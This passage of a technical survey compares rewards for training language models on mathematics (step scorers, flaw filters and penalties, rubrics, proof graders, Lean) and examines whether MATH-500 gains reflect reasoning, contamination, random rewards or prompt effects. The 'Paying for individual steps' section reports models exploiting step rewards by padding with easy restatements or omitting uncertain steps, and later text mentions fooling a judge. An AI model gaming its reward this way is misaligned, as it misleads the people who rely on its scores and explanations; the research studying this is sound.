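One kind of reward model learned to predict whether a solution's final answer matches the reference answer. The other learned to predict whether each step is correct, and it scores a solution by multiplying the step probabilities. A solution with four steps rated 0.95 and one rated 0.3 therefore scores 0.24.

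The step-trained model picked correct answers more often, and its lead grew with the number of solutions it could choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, it picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for majority voting. However, the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The answer-trained model was trained on over ten times as many, while most of the step-labelled solutions were convincing but wrong.

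To separate these causes, the team ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-trained model replaced the human labellers. A small model wrote up to 200 solutions per problem, and the team labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- a label for each step, from the large reward model
- one label for the whole solution, from the large reward model
- one label for the whole solution, from the final-answer check

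Reward models trained on each set then chose among 500 solutions per test problem. Step labels worked best, the large model's whole-solution labels came second, and the final-answer check came last. The two kinds of whole-solution label differ only in their source, so the gap between their results measures the harm done by the answer check's mistakes. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap to unsound solutions that the answer check labels as correct. Some of it may also come from correct answers that the grader wrongly rejected.

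Step labels also worked better than whole-solution labels from the same large model, so knowing where an error occurs helps too. The test counted only final answers, so a reward model got full credit for choosing an unsound solution that ended correctly. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found little difference in final performance between the two kinds of supervision on grade-school problems.

Choosing among finished solutions is also a less demanding test of a reward model than training against it, because the model that wrote the solutions cannot learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

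### Filtering rollouts by their steps

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, introduced PROF, a filter that leaves the reward itself unchanged. It works as follows:

1. Sample more rollouts than the update needs, such as 16 for an update that uses 8, and check their final answers.
2. Have a step scorer rate every step, and average the ratings for each rollout. Deduct points from rollouts with only one step or too many.
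3. Separate the correct rollouts from the wrong ones, and choose how many of each to keep so that the kept set is as close as possible to half correct and half wrong.
4. Among the correct rollouts, keep those with the highest averages. Among the wrong ones, keep either a random selection or those with the lowest averages.
5. Update the model with GRPO on the kept rollouts, using only the answer match as the reward.

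The separation in step 3 matters because wrong solutions often contain many correct steps. When the team ranked all the rollouts together, the filter removed too many of the wrong ones.

The team tested the filter on 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Claude judged 26.28% of the correct responses to be flawed, and dropping the lower-scored half of the correct responses removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50%, so the scorer helped only modestly. By these figures, the filter reduced the flawed share of correct responses from 26% to about 18%, but it also discarded about 44% of the sound ones.

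Discarding a sound rollout wastes computation, but it does not push the model away from that rollout, as a reward of 0 would. The filter can therefore work with a fairly inaccurate scorer. With a weaker scorer of 1.5 billion parameters, the 7B model still reached about 83% on MATH-500.

The table gives MATH-500 accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. "Blended reward" means the team added the average step score to the answer reward instead of filtering.

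| Starting model | Answer match only | Blended reward | Filter on correct rollouts | Filter on both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.3% | 67.6% | 72.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 81.6% | 81.7% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 52.4% | 49.0% |

The better version of the filter gains 1.5 to 2.9 points, but which version is better depends on the model. Among test solutions with correct final answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 6% of those from the model trained with the filter and 8% of those from the model trained with ordinary GRPO.

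The team also restarted solutions from intermediate steps and measured how often eight new continuations reached the right answer. On MATH-500, this success rate was 9.2% higher for the filtered model. This suggests that the filtered model's steps are more likely to lead to the right answer, though it doesn't prove that each step is valid.

### Lower rewards for flawed solutions

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, changed the reward itself. Before training, they had Qwen3-32B look for flaws in three models' rollouts that reached the right answer, and it found them in 20% to 40%. They argue that rewarding these flawed rollouts helps at first, when a model can rarely solve a problem properly but still learns something from reaching the right answer, and that it reinforces bad habits once the model can produce sound solutions.

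A preliminary experiment supports this. When the team gave flawed rollouts the same reward as wrong answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first but ended up higher than with the answer match alone.

FAPO's reward is 1 for a sound solution with a correct answer, 1 − λ for a flawed solution with a correct answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. The default is λ = 1, so a flawed solution with a correct answer gets 0. Because GRPO compares each reward with the group average, a reward of 0 can encourage flawed solutions early in training and discourage them later. The table shows the advantages in two groups of eight solutions.

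| Group | Reward | Sound | Flawed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | answer match | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | FAPO | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | answer match | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | FAPO | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

Flawed solutions get a negative advantage when the ratio of sound to wrong solutions exceeds 2/λ − 1. With λ = 1, this happens when sound solutions outnumber wrong ones.

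The default penalty may be too mild. In a test with the 7B model, the team's performance measure was 32.1 without the penalty, 36.8 with λ = 1, and 39.6 with a penalty that takes effect when there are half as many sound solutions as wrong ones. By the formula, that last setting is λ = 4/3, but the paper lists it as −1/3, the resulting reward for a flawed solution.

A judge used to penalize solutions must be more accurate than one used to filter them, because wrong penalties can push the model away from sound work. The team started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which found 97.9% of the flawed solutions in a test set, but only 69.4% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. Such judges often flagged trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. The team then trained this judge by reinforcement learning, deducting more the further the step it flagged was from the real first error, which discouraged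 guessing. After training, 87.5% of its flags were right, and it still found 91.4% of the flawed solutions.

With this judge, Qwen2.5-32B scored 74.6% on MATH and 42.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.8% and 38.9% with the answer match alone. Training took less than 20% longer. People also read 60 correct-answer solutions from each model, drawn from two AIME exams and a multiple-choice science test, and found 15 flawed solutions from the ordinary model and 9 from the FAPO model. This agrees with the model judge's verdicts, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

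### Paying for individual steps

Both teams also tried rewarding steps directly, and in both cases the model exploited the reward. With Ye and colleagues' blended reward, responses became long and repetitive because extra easy steps raised the average score. Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error. Their model learned to write only the steps it was confident about, which produced the gaps that a process reward should prevent.

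Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, explain the first problem with simple arithmetic. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and the model adds m steps with an average score of s, the overall average changes by

m/(k + m) × (s − r)

Suppose the four steps of a solution have an average score of 0.6. Adding four restatements that each score 0.9 raises the average to 0.75, although they add no new mathematics. Multiplying the step scores, as OpenAI did, prevents this, because another factor of at most 1 cannot raise a product. But a product favours short solutions, so it may encourage a model to skip steps.

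Shihab and colleagues tested five step scorers on 4,687 solutions, many of them to MATH-500 problems. They inserted restatements, reordered independent steps, or added words such as "clearly", none of which should affect a solution's correctness. Inserting restatements raised the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the main scorer in the PROF experiments, by more than 10% for 47.6% of the solutions. Another scorer, Math-Shepherd, was more sensitive to order. The initial correlation between its scores and correctness was only 0.381, and reordering steps lowered it by 0.152.

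A fixed rule can replace the step scorer when the dataset includes intermediate results. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, whose solutions include intermediate calculations, and rewarded the model for the share of its steps that matched them. The model reached 63.73% accuracy, compared with 53.75% when they rewarded only the final answer. Combining the two rewards did not reliably help. A reward with 10% weight on the steps and 90% on the answer gave 49.3% accuracy.

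According to the abstract, the step reward also led to more valid reasoning, but the results table shows the opposite. On 45 questions, 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for the answer-rewarded model. The step-rewarded solutions were also much longer and often contradicted themselves. A model can apparently learn to produce the expected intermediate numbers without connecting them properly. The step reward would be harder to apply to MATH, because its problems can often be solved in several valid ways, with different intermediate results.

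### A rubric for each problem

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer match with a score for the whole solution. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a 10-point rubric for each training problem. Each rubric had to accept any valid method, require the solver to check conditions such as a non-zero denominator, and withhold points for conclusions that did not follow from earlier steps. The team dropped problems on which Gemini's answer differed from the reference answer.

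Gemini then scored sample solutions against the rubrics. In a manual check of 1,320 scores, the team found 12 too high and 7 too low. They used the scores to train a 4-billion-parameter reward model. Its input is the problem, the rubric and the solution, but not the reference answer. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps with this reward and compared the result with the same model trained on answer matching.

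On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. When only the final answer had to be correct, the share rose from about 58% to about 84%. On MATH-500, the rubric-trained model did better at every number of attempts, whether or not the reasoning had to be sound. The main comparison covered only 50 of the 500 problems, but a run on all 500 showed the same pattern. The paper plots these results but does not state the scores.

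Miracle steps, in which the correct result appears without a derivation, fell from 175 to 50. Solutions that neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the longer solutions contained more optional checks that could go wrong.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and checked the final solutions, so the rubric-trained model may have learned what Gemini likes. The error counts also leave out solutions to which Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. Human labels are therefore a better test. Annotators read four solutions per problem from each model, and their verdicts give a more modest picture:

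| Reward in training | Correct answers | Sound solutions | Unsound solutions | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer match | 403 | 251 | 152 | 38% |
| Rubric | 457 | 304 | 153 | 33% |

The rubric-trained model wrote 21% more solutions with sound reasoning. But 33% of its correct answers still came from unsound solutions, and the drop from 38% could be due to chance. The model may also have solved harder problems, where unsound reasoning is more common.

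With 1,024 attempts, a problem counts as solved if the judge approves even one solution, so these figures are a poor guide to the typical solution and magnify any leniency in the judge. Leniency probably did not create the rubric-trained model's gain, because Gemini approved only 1 of its 153 unsound solutions, compared with 8 of 152 from the answer-trained model.

Mang and colleagues also warn that because the reward model stays fixed while the model in training improves, it may give low scores to valid methods that are new to it. Writing the rubrics also requires a model that can already solve the problems.

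### Graders of whole proofs

Some problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to match. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, by Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, introduces ProofGrader, which scores proofs from 0 to 7. It gives OpenAI's o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, and combines the results of several runs. On 435 model-written proofs, its scores differed from those of human experts by an average of 0.926 points.

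Ma and colleagues also used ProofGrader to choose the best of 16 proofs for each problem. The chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 when a yes-or-no grader chose and 4.62 when the choice was based on human scores. Partial credit helps because a yes-or-no grader gives a proof with one small slip the same mark as a worthless one. Ma and colleagues report that another team has used ProofGrader's marking method as a training reward for QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model that writes olympiad proofs.

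A useful reward must also reject invalid proofs, and many leading models are poor at this. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The last column below gives Youden's index J.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 0.52 |
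| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 0.34 |

Some of the correct verdicts were based on wrong reasons. When Kong and colleagues also required a sound explanation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best balanced F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two accuracy rates), at 65.1. These proofs are much harder than solutions to MATH-500 problems, and the team selected ones that were difficult to judge, so the error rates would probably be lower in ordinary training.

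Specialized training helps. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and some repaired proofs, and accepted a proof only if eight separate runs all approved it. On 94 held-out proofs, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones, so J was 0.64. A single run accepted 81.4% of the valid proofs. If the runs made independent mistakes, all eight would approve a valid proof only about 19% of the time. The runs must therefore mostly make the same mistakes, so adding more would not remove an error that a model had learned to exploit.

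Model graders still make mistakes when they have a detailed rubric. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four leading models grade solutions to high-school problems, using a reference answer and a marking scheme for each step. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate on model-written solutions, but its scores were off by at least two points on 12.8% of those and on 28.7% of real students' solutions. Two human graders never differed by that much on a sample of 50 student solutions. The lower rate is more relevant to training, where rewards apply to model-written text, but a model in training may drift towards solutions that are less familiar to the judge.

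### Formal proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematics with a built-in proof checker. A model writes the proof as code. The scorers and graders above estimate whether reasoning is correct, but Lean applies fixed logical rules and accepts a proof only if every step follows from the assumptions and earlier results. A proof with skipped steps earns no reward, however confident its wording.

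However, it only checks the statement it receives, so someone must first translate the problem correctly. In the earlier problem, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. A straightforward translation is "if x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, then x = 14", which is true if x is a rational number. But if the translator declares x and the other numbers to be natural numbers, Lean's division discards remainders and its subtraction stops at zero. Then 2/5 equals 0, every natural number except 3 satisfies the equation, and nobody can prove that x = 14.

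The opposite mistake is more dangerous in training. If the translated assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so the model can earn the reward for a wrong answer.

Problems that ask for an answer raise another difficulty, because a model that supplies the answer itself can restate the question. If asked to express the double sum of 1/(j + k)³ in terms of p and q, it could answer with the double sum and prove that it equals itself. Putting the reference answer in the statement to be proved prevents this, but then the model only has to prove that the sum is p − q, without having to find that result.

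Lean makes many wrong reference answers harmless. If the stored answer to the cosine problem is 28 instead of 152, a correct translation into Lean is a false statement, so it has no proof. Every rollout then gets a reward of 0, and the model does not learn the false rule that leads to 28.

A Lean reward also covers only the formal proof, so a model can earn it and still give a poor explanation in English. Some MATH-500 problems are awkward to formalize, such as the one that asks which runner in a graph was fastest.

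### The case for staying with the answer match

Answer matching already favours sound reasoning to some extent. Let α be the share of a model's solutions that are sound, and ε the chance that an unsound solution still reaches the right answer. Ye and colleagues write the average reward as

α + ε(1 − α)

They use this formula to show how unsound solutions receive undeserved reward. It also shows that a sound solution receives a reward of 1, while an unsound one receives only ε on average. Training on the answer match should therefore make sound solutions more common, unless ε is close to 1.

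Their own results fit this. Claude found flaws in 26% of the correct responses before training and in 8% after ordinary GRPO, so the filter's further reduction to 6% was small by comparison. If ε is 0.2, a rise in α from 36% to 70% would alone produce the fall from 26% to 8%. However, the two measurements probably used different problems, so training may not explain the whole fall.

Ding and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the answer match, but the flawed share of its rollouts with correct answers stayed at around 30%. They used a different judge and measured rollouts from training instead of test solutions. The values of ε may also have differed. When a model can guess or remember an answer, an unsound solution succeeds almost every time, so rewarding the answer match does little to make such solutions rarer. This could be why about half of the correct olympiad answers from DeepSeek-R1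 and QwQ-32B came from unsound solutions even after training on answer rewards.

Answer matching remains a reasonable default for a model that only has to give correct answers to problems like those in MATH-500. The filter added at most 2.9 points on MATH-500, and the penalty added 1.8 on MATH. If users will rely on the explanations, the filter and the penalty are the safest additions because both still require a correct final answer. A model that fools the judge under FAPO can gain only the difference between the rewards for sound and flawed solutions, whereas under a pure process reward it can earn the full reward for a wrong answer.

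Before adding a penalty, a trainer should have people label a sample of the model's correct-answer rollouts and compare the judge's verdicts with those labels. In the rubric study, Gemini flagged 97% of the unsound solutions but also 17% of the sound ones. If sound solutions are already common, penalizing some of them by mistake can do more harm than catching the unsound ones does good. Given 95 sound solutions and 5 unsound ones, the same judge would penalize about 16 of the sound solutions and all 5 unsound ones.

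## Deciding whether a gain on MATH-500 is a gain in reasoning

A model's MATH-500 score can rise after training because the model became better at mathematics, because of chance, because the training data contained test problems, or because the prompt made the untrained model look weaker than it was. The model may also have started writing its answers in a format that the checker marks correct more often. Chance is the easiest of these explanations to rule out, because doing so takes only arithmetic.

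### How much a score varies by chance

A MATH-500 score estimates how often a model would solve problems of this kind, and a different draw of 500 problems would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. With one attempt per problem and an accuracy of p, it is

√(p(1 − p)/500)

The standard error of a MATH-500 score is 1.8 percentage points at 80% and 0.4 at 99%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a score of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 76.5% to 83.5%.

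A comparison of two models is more precise if both attempt the same problems, because only the problems on which they disagree can separate them. Suppose model A solves 410 problems and model B solves 400:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 380 | 30 |
| A wrong | 20 | 70 |

If the models were equally good, each of the 50 disagreements would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test uses this assumption to calculate how often a split of 30 to 20 or more uneven would occur by chance. The answer is about 20% of the time, so this 2-point lead could easily be chance. If the models had disagreed on only 12 problems and A had won 11 of them, the lead would still be 2 points, but a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Readers therefore can't judge a close comparison from the two scores alone, and evaluators should publish each model's result on every problem.

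Attempting each problem several times reduces only part of the error in the score. Suppose a model always solves 300 of the problems and solves the other 200 half the time, for an average of 80%. The standard error is 1.8 percentage points with one attempt per problem and 1.3 with five. Even unlimited attempts would leave 1.1, because the score still depends on which 500 problems are in the test. Treating the 2,500 solutions in Liquid AI's protocol as separate problems would understate the error at 0.8 points. Repeated attempts also don't show how much the result would change if the team retrained the model with different random choices, which would take several training runs to measure.

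GPT-5's 99.4% and o3's 99.2% differ by one problem, which is too little to show that either model is better. Even a perfect score would not be significantly better than GPT-5's. A model with a perfect score would disagree with GPT-5 on only three problems, and if the two were equally good, all three would favor the same model 25% of the time, just as three coin tosses all land the same way 25% of the time.

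MATH-500 can still separate models that miss dozens of its problems, such as small open models and models early in training. Liquid AI uses it to compare quantized models, which store their weights at lower precision to save memory. Most experiments on training rewards also use models that miss this many problems, and the gains they report are often far too large to be due to chance.

### Completing problems from their first words

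A large gain can still mislead if the model has seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked for this contamination by giving models only the beginning of each problem and letting them continue. One prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B instead wrote a question about divisors.

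The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some endings are easy to guess, so the comparisons with Llama and with newer tests matter. Given the first 80% of each problem, Llama completed 17.8% of the problems in MATH-500, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5% of those in LiveMathBench. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 when given only the first 60% of each problem. Guessing cannot explain that rate, so the model's training data almost certainly contained many of the MATH-500 problems.

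Whether the model had memorized the answers is less clear. When given 60% of a question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. But a model that recalls the rest of the question can then work out the answer, and Wu and colleagues found coherent reasoning in many of these responses.

A low completion rate also doesn't prove that a model is free of contamination. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a 2025 article by a researcher who worked on the random-reward experiments described below, suggests that Qwen may have trained on MATH questions with the numbers changed. Such training would raise the model's score without teaching it to reproduce the test word for word.

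### A clean arithmetic test

Wu and colleagues also built RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. A program combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with 1 to 20 steps. One five-step example is 45² − (94/6)/((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81², which equals about 8586.000365.

With such long decimals, a reward of either 1 or 0 would almost always be 0. The team therefore gave partial credit for the true reward, basing half on the absolute error and half on the relative error. An answer of 8,586 gets nearly full credit, while 8,600 gets about 0.5.

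Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others. With the true reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains why random rewards work on MATH-500. Their control, RandomCalculation, does not isolate contamination because it also changes the task from competition problems to long arithmetic. Long arithmetic requires exact calculation at every step, whereas a competition problem may become much easier if the model picks a better approach. Random rewards might therefore fail on RandomCalculation even if they improve reasoning on other unseen problems. New competition problems of similar difficulty would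 be a closer control.

### Random rewards on Qwen and other models

The experiments that started this debate come from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the answer match with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. The first version of the paper, which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote in a critique of seven reinforcement-learning papers, reported these gains:

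| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True | the correct answer | 28.8 points |
| Majority | the model's most common answer | 26.5 points |
| Incorrect | a particular wrong answer | 24.6 points |
| One example | the correct answer to a single training problem | 24.4 points |
| Random | chance | 21.4 points |
| Format | any text in a box | 16.4 points |

The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. In early results published in Interconnects, random rewards raised the score by 15.8 points and true rewards by 24.6. The difference between model families is more consistent. Rewards that helped Qwen often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, random rewards had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or made it worse.

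The gain from random rewards is puzzling because the rewards don't depend on the solution. GRPO reinforces rollouts that receive a 1 and pushes down those that receive a 0. The model's most common habits receive both rewards equally often, so the two effects cancel on average. The gain must therefore have a cause other than how common those habits are.

### Code reasoning and clipping

Shao and colleagues propose that the extra push comes from clipping, a rule that limits how far GRPO moves a token's probability while it makes several updates from the same rollouts. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move freely between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, only pushes back toward it count.

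For a token whose probability starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit, 0.68, can take effect, and it pushes the probability up. Under random rewards, clipping should therefore strengthen tokens the model already strongly prefers.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its solutions as Python code and predicts the result without running it. The share of solutions that did this rose from 65% before training to over 90% after training with spurious rewards, and it rose together with MATH-500 accuracy. According to the slides for *Spurious Rewards* (2025), results without clipping varied more between runs and showed little or no improvement on average.

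*Exploration vs Exploitation* reports nearly the opposite. In repeated runs with the same model, training without clipping often raised MATH-500 accuracy, while training with clipping could lower it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the paper calculates that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. It concludes that clipping can't be the source of the gains.

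The calculation is weaker evidence than the conflicting runs, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the large part of the update points in a different direction each time and mostly cancels out, while a small push in a constant direction adds up. The runs vary so much that both teams would need many more of them to settle the question.

Other evidence supports the narrower claim that the training algorithm matters. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards could raise or lower performance considerably with GRPO and the related PPO, but performance stayed flat with the algorithms RLOO and REBEL. They also tested GRPO on a simple choice problem with no language model. GRPO drifted towards options that were more likely at the start, but a basic policy-gradient method did not.

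Code reasoning cannot be the whole explanation either. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Llama gained from spurious rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle, even though its reasoning patterns differ from Qwen's. Random rewards also did not noticeably change how often Qwen used code on logic puzzles.

### Recall of memorized answers

A model that has memorized MATH-500 may still need training to score well on it. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with spurious rewards. They suggest that this training switches on a route to stored answers that the model had not been using.

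As training with incorrect rewards progressed, Qwen assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of problems and answers. In Llama, both probabilities fell. Yan and colleagues interpret the opposite changes in Qwen as a sign that the model takes a shortcut from the question to a memorized answer.

They then looked for the shortcut inside the model by taking MATH-500 questions that it got wrong before training and right afterwards, and restoring parts of three middle layers to their original weights. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86%. However, the model before training scored 78% on the same questions in this test, even though the team had chosen them because it got them wrong. Small differences in prompting or sampling may therefore explain many of the apparent changes from wrong to right.

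Their most direct test used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to flag prompts likely to trigger recall. When the probe flagged a prompt, the team halved the activity of 50 neurons in one layer.

| Test | Prompts flagged | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, wrong before training and right after | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
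| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| OlymMATH, easy English set | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| Omni-MATH sample | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

The model answered all 128 MATH-500 questions correctly before the selected neurons' activity was halved, and 19 fewer afterwards. McNemar's test gives a probability of about 4 in a million for 19 changes all in one direction, but with a perfect starting score, any disturbance could only lower accuracy. Halving the activity of 50 randomly chosen neurons on the same questions would show whether the selected neurons are special. Accuracy on the newer tests held steady because the probe hardly ever triggered the change there, so the table does not show that the change would leave ordinary reasoning intact.

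This experiment is still the best evidence that recall contributes to the gains, because it directly changes the suspected mechanism. It also suggests that recall's contribution is limited, since the model still gave 109 of the 128 answers after the change. But Yan and colleagues think recall also involves parts of the model they didn't change, so some of the 109 may be memorized too.

### A prompt that hides what the model can do

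Many of the reported gains may come from understated starting scores. Chandak and colleagues compared the starting scores in the seven papers with Qwen's official results and with the standardized tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when evaluated properly. Possible causes include unsuitable prompts and sampling settings, short output limits, and answer extraction that missed correct answers.

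The prompt has a very large effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score. A base model has learned only to continue text, but evaluators often wrap each question in a chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official template sharply lowered the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the template. Training with random rewards improved the instruction-tuned version much less than the base model, because the instruction-tuned version had already learned to use the template.

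*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team that ran the random-reward experiments, reports that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained model's score 19.4 points above its score with Qwen's default prompt. That gain is almost as large as the one from random rewards, and it involved no change to the model's weights.

Graphcore Research's blog post *Spurious Rewards* subtracts about 15 points from each gain to allow for a fairer starting score. This leaves roughly 5 points for random rewards, 15 for true rewards and none for format rewards. With this rough adjustment, the gain from random rewards falls from about three quarters of the gain from true rewards to about a third.

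Recent gains on MATH-500 probably owe little to models getting better at placing the final answer where the grader looks for it. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) rescored stored outputs from base models and versions trained with true rewards, using an extractor that reads answers both inside and outside a box. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the readable outputs from both kinds of model contained a box, so extractors that read only boxes gave the trained models almost no advantage.

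On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, by contrast, 82% of the gain measured with common extractors for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models disappeared under Lyu's extractor. On one science test, a gain of 30.6 points shrank to 9.8. A gain on MATH-500 followed by a gain on a general-knowledge test is therefore weak evidence that better reasoning has transferred, unless someone has checked how the models state their answers. For a 32-billion-parameter pair, however, almost none of the gain came from format.

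### Latent ability

The broadest explanation is that the model could already solve more problems than its score suggested, and almost any training can bring out that ability. *Mirage or Method?* links the unusual results to how well the pretrained model does on the task when given several attempts. This would explain why the same reward helps Qwen on mathematics and Llama on certain puzzles.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that memorized test answers aren't necessary, in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems to test versions of OLMo-2 7B saved at different points in its training. The table shows average gains after 500 steps of reinforcement learning.

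| Version of OLMo-2 | Starting accuracy | Gain with true rewards | Gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of general pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Early in mid-training | 13.5% | not given here | 26.8 points |

Mid-training is a later stage of pretraining on more selective, task-focused data. The eight runs varied widely, and four of them, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, produced most of the 26.8-point average gain. That was also the best result among twelve mid-training versions. The worst version lost 11.8 points on average, and only three gained more than 10. Random rewards can therefore draw out a large improvement on unseen problems, but not reliably.

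In another experiment, Mao and colleagues tested whether the model needed real problems in training. They replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the whole prompt was random, no run exceeded 23% at any evaluation. The instruction was apparently enough to make the model answer in a way that training could strengthen.

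The 68.5% is the score of the best run, which was selected by its test score, so the selection used the correct answers even though the training did not. The average over all runs is a fairer measure of what random rewards do. Mao and colleagues also accept that the model may only have learned to produce answers more reliably, which would be useful but would not require new mathematical understanding.

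*Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. A Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before an unclipped run became unstable. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less. Both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so this experiment cannot rule out recall as the cause of the gain, but it suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce one.

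The paper's mathematical explanation is less convincing. It estimates the average learning signal lost to random rewards as c(G − c)/G when c of G rollouts are correct. A perfect reward would provide a signal of exactly this size, so random rewards lose all of it on average. The loss is smaller for a strong model only because there is less signal to lose. With 16 rollouts, it is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. The formula can explain why training is steadier for a strong model, but not why its accuracy rises.

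### Controls for a claimed gain

These explanations can all be partly true, and how much each contributes probably differs between models. A team can show that its reward improves reasoning without settling the debate, but it needs controls that would show whether another explanation accounts for the gain.

1. **Train with random rewards.** Keep the starting model, training problems, number of steps and all other settings the same. If the new method adds 24 points and random rewards add 21, only 3 points count in favour of the method's reward. Run both several times, because the runs by Mao and colleagues show how misleading a single one can be. Choose the checkpoint by a rule fixed in advance, without looking at the test scores.
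2. **Repeat the experiment on a second model family.** *Spurious Rewards* recommends this along with the random-reward run. The second model should complete few of the test problems from partial prompts. Yan and colleagues found no sign of memorization in OLMo-2 7B, but Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so moving to a newer Qwen model is not enough. A method that fails on the second family may still be sound if that model knows too little mathematics to benefit.
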